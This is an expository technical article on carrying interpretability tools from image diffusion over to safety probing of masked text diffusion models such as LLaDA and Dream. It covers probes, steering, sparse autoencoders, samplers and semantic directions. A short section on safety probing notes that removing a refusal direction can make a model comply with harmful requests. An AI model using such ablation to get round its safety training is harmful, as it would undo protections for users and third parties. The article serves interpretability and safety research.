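# Transferring image diffusion interpretability methods to safety probing of text diffusion models

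## How image diffusion, masked text diffusion and probes work

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by reversing corruption. In training, it receives real examples corrupted to varying degrees and learns to predict what the corruption removed. To generate something new, it starts from fully corrupted input and repairs it over many passes. Image diffusion models use random noise as the corruption. Masked text diffusion models, a more recent kind of language model, replace tokens (words or pieces of words) with a placeholder called the mask token and learn to fill them in over several steps. Autoregressive language models, the kind behind most chatbots, instead write one token at a time from left to right.

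Over years of studying image diffusion models, researchers have found where the network represents particular concepts, worked out what each denoising step determines, and removed unwanted concepts. The same tools might help answer safety questions about text diffusion models, such as whether the network represents a request as harmful. How well the tools transfer depends on how similar the two kinds of model are in how they generate outputs and how they work internally.

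### Image diffusion

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that later image models build on. Take a clean image x_0, which to the network is a long list of pixel values, and a list e of the same length, filled with random draws from a standard normal distribution. The noisy image at step t mixes the two:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

The number a_t starts just below 1 and shrinks towards 0 over 1,000 steps, so the picture fades while the noise grows. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, the picture's coefficient √a_t ends at about 0.006. The formula gives the noisy image at any step without computing the earlier ones, which saves computation during training.

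The denoiser is the network that undoes this. It receives x_t and t and outputs a guess at the noise, e_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the network's weights. Training picks a random image, a random step and random noise, then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖e − e_θ(x_t, t)‖². A guess at the noise is also a guess at the clean picture, because one can solve the mixing formula for x_0:

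x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · e_θ(x_t, t)) / √a_t

To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until the timestep t reaches zero. At every step, a researcher can view the denoiser's current prediction of the finished image.

The squared error above gives every noise level the same weight. A strict likelihood objective would put more weight on nearly clean images. Ho and colleagues found that dropping this extra weight reduced the distance between generated and real images (the FID score, lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17 on a standard set of small photographs. In *Diffusion language models* (2023), Sander Dieleman, who has worked on both image and text diffusion, explains this by saying that low noise levels correspond to fine detail, which the human eye largely ignores. He doubted that language has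 any such detail to ignore, and the text models below keep the likelihood weighting.

For several years the denoiser was almost always a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then expands it again. Text prompts enter through cross-attention, which lets each image location draw on the words of the prompt, as *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes. The activations at the narrow middle form the h-space, which attracted interpretability researchers because it determines most of the image's high-level content, according to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023). But *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) stresses that part of the signal bypasses the middle through skip connections, which carry information straight from the shrinking half to the expanding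 half.

Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture that language models use. Their diffusion transformer works on a compressed version of the image, a 32 × 32 grid for a picture of 256 × 256 pixels. The smallest patches they tried cover 2 × 2 cells, which turns the grid into a sequence of 256 patches. The largest model passes these through 28 layers of equal width, so it has no narrow middle like the U-Net's. By 2025 this design had replaced the U-Net in advanced image models, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025). The change helps with moving image methods to text because the newer image models resemble text models much more closely. However, many of the classic findings come from the U-Net's narrow middle, which neither the newer image models nor text models have.

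Most image models also rely on classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one denoiser both with and without the condition c (a class label in their experiments, a prompt in later models) by blanking the condition at random during training. At each denoising step they then combine the two predictions:

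ẽ = (1 + w) · e_θ(x_t, c) − w · e_θ(x_t)

With w = 0 this is the ordinary conditional prediction. Larger values push the image further in the direction the condition already moves it, which improves fidelity but reduces variety. Sources define the strength differently, so their numbers are easy to confuse. Peebles and Xie use a scale s equal to 1 + w, so s = 1 means no extra push, while in the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) a strength of 0 means that the condition has no effect.

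### Masked text diffusion

No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so one cannot add a little noise to a word as one can to a pixel. One way out is to turn tokens into vectors and add noise to those. The models in most of the safety experiments corrupt the tokens themselves instead. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced the best known of them, LLaDA. For each training text they draw a mask rate t between 0 and 1, replace each token by the mask token independently with probability t, and have the denoiser predict all the hidden tokens at once. The loss is

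L = − average of (1/t) · Σ log p_θ(x_0^i | x_t), summing over the hidden positions i

Here p_θ(x_0^i | x_t) is the probability the denoiser gives to the correct token at position i. The cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0 when the probability is 1, about 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

The factor 1/t compensates for the varying number of hidden tokens. In a six-token text, t = 1/2 hides three tokens on average and counts each twice, while t = 1/6 hides one on average and counts it six times, so the expected total weight is six in both cases. With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which makes LLaDA a proper generative model. Older masked language models such as BERT, which hide a fixed share of the tokens, lack that guarantee. Because training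 covers every mask rate, interpretability researchers can also give the denoiser a reply at any stage of completion, and the input will still resemble its training data.

After this pre-training, LLaDA learns to follow instructions by training on pairs of prompts and replies. The loss stays the same, except that only reply tokens are masked.

Generation starts from the prompt followed by a reply of only mask tokens, whose length the user sets in advance. The model fills any positions the answer does not need with a learned end-of-text marker. Each denoising step lowers the mask rate from t to some smaller value s. The denoiser predicts every masked token, and the sampler then remasks some of those predictions so that about a fraction s of the reply stays masked. In theory, the sampler should choose at random, remasking each prediction with probability s/t, but Nie and colleagues often keep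 the most probable predictions and remask the rest, which they call low-confidence remasking.

Suppose a user asks for help forging a signature, and the model generates a six-token reply in three denoising steps. In the table, each word is one token, □ is a mask, and the probabilities are invented.

| Step | Mask rate | Reply going in | Top guess at each hidden position | Reply coming out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
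| 1 | 1 → 2/3 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | I 0.95, cannot 0.60, help 0.55, with 0.30, with 0.35, that 0.80 | I □ □ □ □ that |
| 2 | 2/3 → 1/3 | I □ □ □ □ that | cannot 0.88, help 0.90, you 0.52, with 0.75 | I cannot help □ □ that |
| 3 | 1/3 → 0 | I cannot help □ □ that | you 0.93, with 0.97 | I cannot help you with that |

In the first step, the denoiser predicts "with" twice in a row. It predicts each position separately, so neighbouring guesses can clash, and remasking removes the weak ones before they affect later steps. The last word of the reply also appears before the second word. The word that makes this a refusal is only the third-best guess at first. The rest of the probability at that position might well include "can" at, say, 0.30, and the finished text would not show it.

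LLaDA can also divide a long reply into blocks and fill them from left to right, using the procedure above within each block. The generation order is then partly autoregressive.

Dieleman warned in 2023 that leaving continuous noise behind tends to mean giving up classifier-free guidance. LLaDA has a version of it all the same. The sampler runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once with a row of masks in the prompt's place, then combines the two:

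p̃(reply) ∝ p(reply | prompt)^(1+w) / p(reply | masked prompt)^w

where both predictions also depend on the partly filled reply. Taking logarithms gives (1 + w) times one prediction minus w times the other, the same combination as for images. An example from Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, gives an idea of what the prompt-free half looks like. The hidden prompt asked for an author's full name. When only "The" was visible in the reply, the model completed it to "The answer is: False." When "The author's full name is" was visible, it supplied a complete name, and the wrong one. The visible part of a reply carries a good deal of structure without any help from the prompt.

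### The models in the experiments

Most experiments use a handful of open models. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and then on 4.5 million prompt–reply pairs, with no reinforcement learning. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model further on 350,000 pairs of a preferred and a less preferred reply to produce LLaDA-1.5. Preference training normally needs the exact probability of a whole reply, but a masked model can be used to compute only a noisy estimate of a bound on it, so most of their method is aimed at reducing the noise. The two models are convenient for probing because any difference between their hidden states comes from the preference training.

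In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and trained it on 580 billion more tokens to fill in masks. They kept Qwen's prediction offset, so the hidden state at position i predicts the token at position i + 1. In LLaDA, the state at a masked position predicts the token at that same position. The state that predicts the first reply token is therefore at the last prompt token in Dream, but at the first reply position in LLaDA. Probe comparisons between the two models that ignore this shift are off by one position.

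MMaDA (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) builds on LLaDA and handles images as well as text. It converts a 512 × 512 pixel image into 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 and applies the masked loss to both image and text tokens, so it generates images without Gaussian noise. Two smaller models, MDLM (Sahoo and colleagues) and SEDD (Lou, Meng and Ermon), come from the research that led to LLaDA. SEDD learns ratios between the probabilities of different texts instead of the probabilities of hidden tokens. MDLM and SEDD are both about the size of the smaller GPT-2 models, which is too small for learning much about refusals, but analyzing them takes little compute.

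None of these is state of the art any more. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens. Its base version averages 63.9 over eight benchmarks, against 51.1 for LLaDA, 61.4 for Dream and 63.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scales the approach to 100 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma uses uniform-state diffusion, which starts from random tokens instead of masks. Probing results on LLaDA-8B therefore come from a fairly weak, lightly post-trained model, and a stronger one might organise its hidden states differently.

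### Probes, directions, steering and sparse autoencoders

Tokens are discrete, but as Dieleman points out in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), the network first turns each token into a vector of real numbers and works only with such vectors from then on. This is why tools from image models can be applied to text models. In LLaDA-8B, which has 32 layers, each hidden state (written h below) consists of 4,096 numbers. The six-token reply above, with its three denoising steps, produces 6 × 32 × 3 = 576 response states, many of them at positions that are still masked. A researcher has to choose which of these states to read.

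A linear probe is the simplest way of reading one. It computes

P(property | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The researcher fits the vector w and the number b to labeled examples, such as hidden states from harmful and harmless prompts. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples that were not used in training.

A contrastive direction needs no training. It is the difference between two averages:

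d = (mean of h over examples with the property) − (mean of h over examples without it)

The product d · h then scores how far a new state lies towards the property. A probe is often more accurate than the difference of means because it can discount dimensions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. The difference of means does not correct for such variation, but it describes how the two groups differ, which tends to make it better for changing the model's behaviour.

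Such a change is called steering. During generation the researcher replaces h with

h' = h + α · d

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. To remove the property instead, one scales d to length 1, calls the result u, and subtracts the part of h that lies along it: h' = h − (h · u) · u.

Probes and contrastive directions both require the researcher to name the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. In the form that Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, give for text diffusion models, with z for the feature strengths:

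z = ReLU(W_E · h + b_E), ĥ = W_D · z + b_D

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ |z_j|

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the reconstruction ĥ, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes using many features. Each column of W_D is the direction v_f of one feature f, and researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained on LLaDA and Dream have about 16,000 features each and enforce sparsity directly, by keeping only the K strongest features for each state. Steering with a feature uses h' = h + α · m_f · v_f, where m_f adjusts the steering strength to the scale of the sample.

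Steering a text diffusion model also requires choosing which denoising steps to edit. Only the current text carries over from one step to the next, and the denoiser recomputes its hidden states each time, so an edit affects later steps only through the tokens it changed. Wang and colleagues therefore repeat the edit at every step, either at all positions or only at those still masked.

### Why a readable property may be an unused one

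A probe can decode a property from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that property. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, h_1 and h_2, and the next layer computes only 3 · h_1. Suppose also that h_2 is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. A probe that reads h_2 will classify every prompt correctly, but changing h_2 would not change the model's output.

In real networks, a probe can easily pick up information that doesn't determine what the model will do. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has to encode a prompt's topic, language and tone regardless of how the model responds to them. In a masked text diffusion model, every reply position also has access to the entire prompt from the first step, so a probe on a position that is still masked may detect that the prompt mentions explosives well before anything about the reply is settled. The probe may also have learned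 a confound such as length, if the harmful prompts in its training set are longer than the harmless ones.

Steering is the usual way to test whether a model uses a direction that a probe has found. If pushing states along a refusal direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction makes it comply with harmful ones, then the direction has a causal effect on refusal. A large enough push in any direction will disturb the output, so the researcher should compare the push with one of the same length in a random direction and check that the text remains fluent. An intervention can fail even if the model uses the direction, because the network may hold the same information in a second place, or because the denoiser can rebuild the property from the prompt at the next step if the edit was made only once. A probe can also fail when the property is present, because the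 network may encode it in a way that no linear probe can detect.

### What safety probing looks for

Safety probing applies these tools to four properties, and they differ in where the labels come from and in what counts as success.

Harmfulness is a property of the prompt, so a request can be labelled before the model generates anything, and a good probe could detect a harmful request before the first denoising step ends. Refusal is harder to label because researchers have to generate replies and judge them. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get around the model's safety training, is a harmful request that the model does not refuse. If a probe is trained and tested only on plain harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers helpfully, researchers cannot tell whether the probe has learned to detect harmfulness or refusal.

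Identifying false answers requires a reference to check them against. A model may give a false answer because it lacks the fact, or despite carrying the correct answer in its hidden states. A probe that separates true answers from false ones may detect only the model's uncertainty, which would be useful as a warning but would not be evidence that the model represents truth.

The last target is knowledge that someone has tried to remove by unlearning, such as private details about a person. Lee and colleagues count unlearning as successful when the model no longer gives high probability to the memorised reply. A model could pass this output test while its hidden states still contain the answer. Here a decodable trace matters even if the model never uses it, because someone with access to the weights might recover the fact. But the prober has to show that the probe did not learn the fact from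 its own training labels. The cleanest control is to train the same probe on a model that never saw the data.

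## What changes when noise is replaced by masks

Many image methods use the noise as well as the network that removes it. Researchers blend two noisy images, trace a photograph back to the noise that would generate it, and use the timestep to judge how far a picture has formed. None of these techniques works directly with masks. The hidden states of a text model are still ordinary vectors, so probes and steering can carry over, but methods that rely on the noise need a substitute for it.

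### A mask keeps no trace of the word

A noisy image still contains the clean one, multiplied by √a_t, so each noisy pixel is weak evidence about the clean pixel, and the denoiser can combine this evidence across thousands of neighbours. A masked token gives no such evidence. *Continuously Augmented Discrete Diffusion model for Categorical Generative Modeling* (Zheng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "information void", because a token's signal-to-noise ratio drops from 1 to 0 when a mask replaces it. If the hidden word could be "Language" or "Diffusion", the mask favours neither, so the denoiser has to infer the word from the prompt and the visible part of the reply.

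Evidence about the reply therefore arrives in whole words. Suppose that five tokens carry everything harmful in a reply, such as the names of five chemicals, and that each token is hidden independently with probability t. The probability that all five are hidden is t^5:

- at mask rate 0.9, 0.9^5 = 0.59
- at mask rate 0.5, 0.5^5 = 0.03

At mask rate 0.9, all the harmful tokens in a reply that contains five of them are masked in 59% of cases, so a probe has no harmful token to detect. In the other 41%, at least one harmful token is visible and intact. Average accuracy mixes these two situations, so reporting accuracy by the number of visible harmful tokens is more informative. The effect is strongest when only a few words are harmful. With fifty harmful tokens, the chance that all are masked is only 0.005.

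A probe that succeeds while all five words are hidden has probably detected the request, or the model's expectation of the reply.

### The timestep drops out

In an image model, the denoiser needs the noise level to interpret its input. Suppose a pixel's clean value is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and its noisy value is 0.5. If a_t is 0.9, the clean value is 1 with probability 0.9999. If a_t is 0.2, that probability is only 0.64.

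Masked text works differently, as Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, proved. Consider a partly masked text x_t with m hidden and v visible tokens. Masking ignores what the tokens are, so every clean text that agrees with the visible tokens produces this exact pattern with the same probability, t^m · (1 − t)^v. Summing over all those clean texts gives

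p_t(x_t) = t^m · (1 − t)^v · p_0(visible tokens)

where p_0 is the probability in clean text. Now keep only the texts that have token k at hidden position i:

p_t(x_t and x_0^i = k) = t^m · (1 − t)^v · p_0(visible tokens and x_0^i = k)

Dividing the second line by the first gives the ideal prediction for that position. The factor for the mask pattern appears in both, so it cancels:

p(x_0^i = k | x_t) = p_0(x_0^i = k | visible tokens)

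The right-hand side doesn't depend on t, so given the same visible tokens, the ideal prediction is the same at the second step as at the two-hundredth. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* and found that networks trained without t as an input performed about as well as those trained with it. LLaDA doesn't take t as an input.

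The number and pattern of visible tokens replace the timestep. The mask rate measures only the number. In the six-token refusal "I cannot help you with that", there are 20 ways to show three tokens, and "cannot" is visible in 10 of them. All 20 have a mask rate of one half, but they give a refusal probe very different inputs. Ye and colleagues accounted for this when training Dream. Their loss weights each hidden token by the visible tokens around it, with nearer ones counting more, because a word with visible neighbours is in effect less noisy than one in the middle of a gap.

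The cancellation also affects how researchers should count observations. If a denoising step reveals no token, a network without a time input computes the same hidden states at the next step. A 1,000-step run on a six-token reply can change the text at most six times, so nearly all of its hidden states are duplicates.

Trained networks do represent the mask rate, though. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small masked models with no time input and fitted a linear probe to predict the share of hidden tokens from the state at a single position. The probe could not predict this share from the input embeddings, but after the first attention layer it explained 82 to 91% of the variance. They then copied the state's component along the mask-rate direction from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one. This made the prediction less certain, moving it on average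 about 40% of the way toward the heavily masked run's uncertainty (13 to 88% across individual models). A change of the same size in a random direction had little effect.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network can count the masks in its input. But it is another possible confound for safety probes. If the harmful examples in a probe's training set have more masks than the harmless ones, the probe can separate them by mask rate alone. Matching the two sets on the number and position of masks prevents this.

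### No continuous path joins two texts

The denoiser can process a blend of two images because the blend is still an array of pixel values, but a masked model is never trained on blends of two token embeddings.

Gradient-based guidance has the same problem. To guide an image towards some property, one can compute how a classifier's score changes with each pixel and shift the pixels slightly to raise the score. But a token can only be swapped for another token. According to *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (2024), exact guidance requires evaluating D × (S − 1) possible swaps, for D positions and S possible tokens. For a 128-token reply and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 6.4 million swaps at every denoising step.

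*Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a shortcut. It represents each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and treats the classifier as if it were also defined between those vectors. One forward and one backward pass then estimate the score of every possible swap:

score(x') ≈ score(x) + ∇score(x) · (x' − x)

*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) points out that this expansion has no formal guarantee for discrete data. It is accurate for small changes, but replacing a word is a large change. Input gradients can therefore suggest which words matter to a harm classifier, but confirming that a word matters requires replacing it and running the classifier again. Gradients with respect to hidden states don't have this problem, because those states are continuous.

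The most serious loss is inversion, which image researchers use to edit real photographs. *OSMGen* (2025) explains the procedure and applies it to satellite images. The sampler adds no fresh randomness, so each step is deterministic and can be reversed. Researchers run the steps in reverse from the photograph to some noise level, then denoise from there under a new prompt. Denoising under the original prompt approximately recovers the photograph, so the noisy version still contains enough information to identify it.

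A fully masked reply identifies nothing, because every six-token reply turns into the same six masks. Making the sampler deterministic doesn't help. *DICE* (2024) instead stores the randomness that would have produced the original. A sampler can draw a token from probabilities π_k by adding random noise g_k to each log-probability and taking the largest:

token = the k that maximises log π_k + g_k

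*DICE* records noise values consistent with the original tokens and reuses them during editing. This makes reconstruction possible, but the information about the original is in the stored noise, so a researcher can't find it in the masked text.

### Samplers fix words and choose their order

An image sampler updates every pixel at every step, so later steps can repair earlier mistakes. A standard masked sampler changes only hidden tokens, so a token can't change once it is revealed. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains that masked models don't learn to revise because the corruption process never produces examples of revision.

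If the sampler reveals two separately predicted words in the same step, any clash between them also becomes permanent. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell". Suppose the model assigns equal probability to "she sells" and "they sell". Each position then has two options with probability 0.5, and drawing them independently produces "she sell" or "they sells" half the time. Revealing one word first avoids this, because the prediction for the second word is then conditioned on the first. The top guesses at several hidden positions in an intermediate prediction may likewise form a sentence to which the model assigns almost no probability, so reading them together requires the same caution.

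In practice, samplers use confidence to choose the order in which they unmask tokens. Kuleshov and colleagues report that every open-source diffusion language model uses some such rule, which improves the text considerably. However, the t-independence result assumed that masking ignores content. Under a confidence rule, the positions still masked are the ones where the denoiser was unsure, so the mask pattern carries information that the network did not need to use in training, where masking was random. A probe trained on randomly masked replies may also perform differently on replies from a real sampler.

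The network and the sampler therefore both determine the order in which words appear. Zhu and colleagues, for example, improved LLaDA's results by setting the confidence of the end-of-text marker to zero, without changing the network. Researchers should repeat the measurement with another sampler before attributing a result such as Dream's late commitment to the network alone.

"Remasking" refers to two procedures, only one of which lets a sampler revise words it has already revealed. LLaDA's low-confidence remasking rejects only predictions from the current step, so words revealed earlier stay fixed. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a sampler that can also hide words revealed earlier. In its LLaDA experiments with 32-token replies, the ordinary sampler first reveals 28 tokens. For the next 32 steps, the new sampler hides the visible tokens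 with the lowest confidence scores and reveals the same number. It replaces one token per step on an arithmetic puzzle and four on a test of common falsehoods. The ordinary sampler then fills the remaining gaps. During those 32 steps, the text can keep changing while the mask rate stays at one eighth, so the mask rate no longer measures progress.

Filling a reply block by block from left to right also changes the pattern of masks. Zhu and colleagues tried block lengths from 8 to 128. If a 256-token reply has blocks of 32, then at mask rate 0.5 the first four blocks are complete and the last four are fully masked. Without blocks, the same mask rate could leave masks scattered throughout the reply. Comparing replies filled with and without blocks at equal mask rates would confuse the effect of the blocks with the effect of the model.

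### Attention in both directions

In an autoregressive model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the prompt's hidden states don't depend on the reply. In LLaDA, every position attends to every other, so the prompt's hidden states change as the reply fills in. Anyone probing the prompt for harmfulness therefore has to specify the state of the reply, such as all masks. All mask tokens also enter the network with the same embedding, so a masked position has to get its content from other positions.

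Catruna and Radoi studied how this happens in models trained from scratch. They looked at induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and copies the token that followed it. Each test sequence was 256 random tokens repeated once, so a model could predict the hidden token only by copying. They measured how much the repetition raised that token's log-probability.

In the two-layer masked models, one attention head in the first layer copies information from the left neighbour into the masked position, and another does the same for the right neighbour. Heads in the second layer then attend to a position with matching neighbours and copy the word there. This works about equally well whether the matching passage comes before or after the mask (scores of 4.13 and 4.07). When only the left neighbours are visible, the masked model scores 2.23, below the 3.46 of a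 matched autoregressive model. With both sides visible it reaches 4.39, so its advantage comes from seeing more context. These models have at most three layers and no feed-forward parts, so the finding shows how masked positions can gather content but doesn't establish that LLaDA uses the same circuit.

For models converted from autoregressive ones, another question is how much of the original computation survives. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with its converted version, DiffuLLaMA. For each model and task, it estimates which connections between components contribute most to the correct answer and keeps the top 1,000. The table shows roughly how many of these connections the two models in each pair share, calculated from the reported overlaps, and the average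 layer of the important components, weighted by their contribution.

| Task | Shared, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Shared, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the right person in a short story | 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Give a year later than the one stated | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Combine numbers to reach a target | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 60 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
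| Fill a gap in a text | 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The first two tasks depend mainly on earlier text, while the last two depend on the whole sequence. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of the old computation on the first two and moves it to earlier layers on the last two. The shift in depth supports this better than the overlap in connections does, since Qwen and Dream share more connections on gap-filling than on naming. The shared connections still matter for naming, because removing them cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other connections left it at 92.4%. Individual components in the converted models tended to favour particular output words less sharply, so switching off a single component may reveal less in Dream than in Qwen.

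The comparison covers only prompts that both models answered correctly, about a fifth of the number-puzzle prompts, and it includes no safety task. Refusal depends heavily on the prompt, which might help a refusal direction from Qwen work in Dream too. But the best layer in Qwen may not be the best in Dream, so researchers should search all layers again.

### Uniform-state and continuous text diffusion

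Uniform-state diffusion replaces tokens with random ones, so no position is marked as hidden and the denoiser can revise any token. According to Google, DiffusionGemma's sampler puts a random token back wherever confidence drops. Revealed words are therefore not permanent, at least until a 256-token block is finished. Clashes between words chosen in the same step can still occur, but later steps can correct them.

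The noise level also matters again, because the denoiser has to estimate which tokens are genuine. Suppose the context gives a word a probability of 1 in 1,000, the word is present in the corrupted text, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The probability that the word is genuine is 0.98 if the corruption replaced half of all tokens, but 0.34 if it replaced 99%. A replacement token still contains no information about the original, and there is no continuous path between texts.

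DiffusionGemma, which researchers have audited for transparency, differs from LLaDA in two other ways that affect probing. It processes the prompt with left-to-right attention, so the prompt's states stay fixed while it generates the reply. It also passes internal vectors from one denoising step to the next, as Kuleshov and colleagues describe, so an edit to its hidden states could persist even if no token changes.

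Continuous text diffusion, which adds Gaussian noise to token vectors, is the form of text diffusion closest to image diffusion. It restores graded evidence, a meaningful noise level, interpolation and deterministic sampling. Every position can change at every step, and in principle even a one-step model can choose words that fit together. As Dieleman recounts in *Continuous diffusion language models*, researchers largely abandoned the approach after 2023, when one such model proved 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one, but returned to it in 2026.

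Noise removes information about tokens less gradually than it does about images, however. Dieleman notes that most noise levels destroy either almost none or almost all of the information about which token a vector represents, so developers adapt the noise schedule to spend more steps in the narrow range between. An image method that compares evenly spaced noise levels could miss most of the transition.

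Zheng, Gong and colleagues propose a hybrid that keeps the masks but gives each masked position a noisy vector as a hint. In training, the hint comes from the true word and carries graded evidence about it. During generation the true word is unknown, and *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the hint contains only the model's own earlier predictions. A probe on the hint during generation would therefore read those predictions.

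## Semantic directions inside the network

Probing and steering both depend on directions that keep the same meaning across inputs and multiple denoising steps. For example, a vector that adds a smile to one face should also add one to other faces. Researchers found a U-Net layer where directions largely behave this way. Text models have no such layer, so researchers have had to look for directions at particular tokens and depths.

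### The h-space and the asymmetric update

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, wanted to edit images without retraining the model. An obvious way is to shift the predicted noise at each step, but this hardly changes the image. The deterministic sampler builds each new image from two terms:

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · e_θ(x_t, t)

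The first term is the predicted clean image, and the second puts back the right amount of noise for the next step. The clean-image prediction x̂_0 is itself computed by subtracting the predicted noise, so a shift Δe in that noise pushes the two terms in opposite directions. The net change is

[√(1 − a_{t−1}) − √(a_{t−1}/a_t) · √(1 − a_t)] · Δe

With a_t = 0.5 and a_{t−1} = 0.505, a plausible spacing for a 1,000-step schedule, the two parts are 0.704 and 0.711, so the difference is only −0.007 · Δe.

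Kwon and colleagues therefore use an asymmetric update. They run the denoiser with and without the edit and use the edited prediction only in the first term. In the example, the change is then −0.711 · Δe, about a hundred times larger.

They also moved the edit from the predicted noise to the narrowest layer of the U-Net, the h-space. If h_t stands for its activations at step t and Δh_t for the edit, the update becomes

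x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · x̂_0(h_t + Δh_t) + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · e_θ(h_t)

In their model for 256 × 256 images, this layer is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers in each cell. To find the shift for "smiling", they trained a small network to produce Δh_t. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well images match texts, to reward changes to the image that matched the change from "face" to "smiling face". A penalty kept the rest of the image from changing too much. When they repeated this at other layers, early layers produced hardly any visible change. The two layers next to the narrowest one worked but were difficult to tune, and later layers produced severe artifacts.

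The edit applies only early in generation, from step 1,000 down to step 513 for a smile. The sampler then runs normally and adds fresh noise near the end to improve image quality. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on this three-stage process.

Kwon and colleagues reported four properties of h-space:

- Homogeneity: a shift fitted to one face has the same effect on other faces.
- Linearity: larger multiples of a shift have stronger effects, and negative multiples reverse them, even though training included no negative ones. Adding the shifts for "young" and "sad" makes a face both young and sad.
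- Robustness: a random shift as large as the one for a smile leaves the image realistic, while a comparable shift in the predicted noise badly distorts it.
- Consistency across steps: one fixed vector can replace the separate shifts for each step, with similar results.

The evidence is mostly example images from models trained on one kind of picture, such as faces or churches. Consistency also weakens late in generation, when the best shift for each step diverges from the average shift. In a model trained on ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object, h-space did not divide neatly by class. Images of a single orange, a group of oranges and a cut orange all had different representations.

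*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* reports that edits also work without the asymmetric update, though less strongly. Applying the shift to both terms saves one of the two denoiser passes. This is compatible with the cancellation above, because the small remainders can add up over hundreds of steps if the shift points the same way at every step.

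### Finding directions without labels

The CLIP method requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* instead uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the activations vary most. The researchers generated many random faces, saved the h-space activations at each step, and computed the principal components. Several corresponded to pose, gender, age or smiling. Shifting the activations by the same amount in random directions changed the images only slightly, and larger random shifts degraded them.

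PCA mostly found changes that affect the whole face. For local changes, the researchers used the denoiser's Jacobian, J = ∂e_θ/∂h, which contains the derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the h-space activations. A small shift Δh changes the prediction by about J · Δh, so the shifts that change it most for their length are the right singular vectors of J with the largest singular values. In a model with Kwon and colleagues' dimensions, J would have about 6.4 billion entries, so the researchers never computed it in full. They started from random vectors and repeatedly multiplied them by JᵀJ, which needs only derivatives along those vectors. Some of the resulting directions opened or closed the eyes or the mouth, with similar effects on other faces.

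Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, start from the noisy image instead. Distances between noisy images say little about meaning, so Park and colleagues measure a change v to the noisy image by how far it moves the h-space activations:

‖v‖² = vᵀ Jᵀ J v, with J = ∂h/∂x_t

This is called a pullback metric because it carries ordinary distance in h-space back to the images. The image changes with the greatest length under this metric, relative to their size in pixel space, are again singular vectors of J. For each edit, Park and colleagues move the noisy image along one of these vectors once, at a single step. To reuse a direction on another image, they map it into h-space, project it onto the new image's main directions, and map it back.

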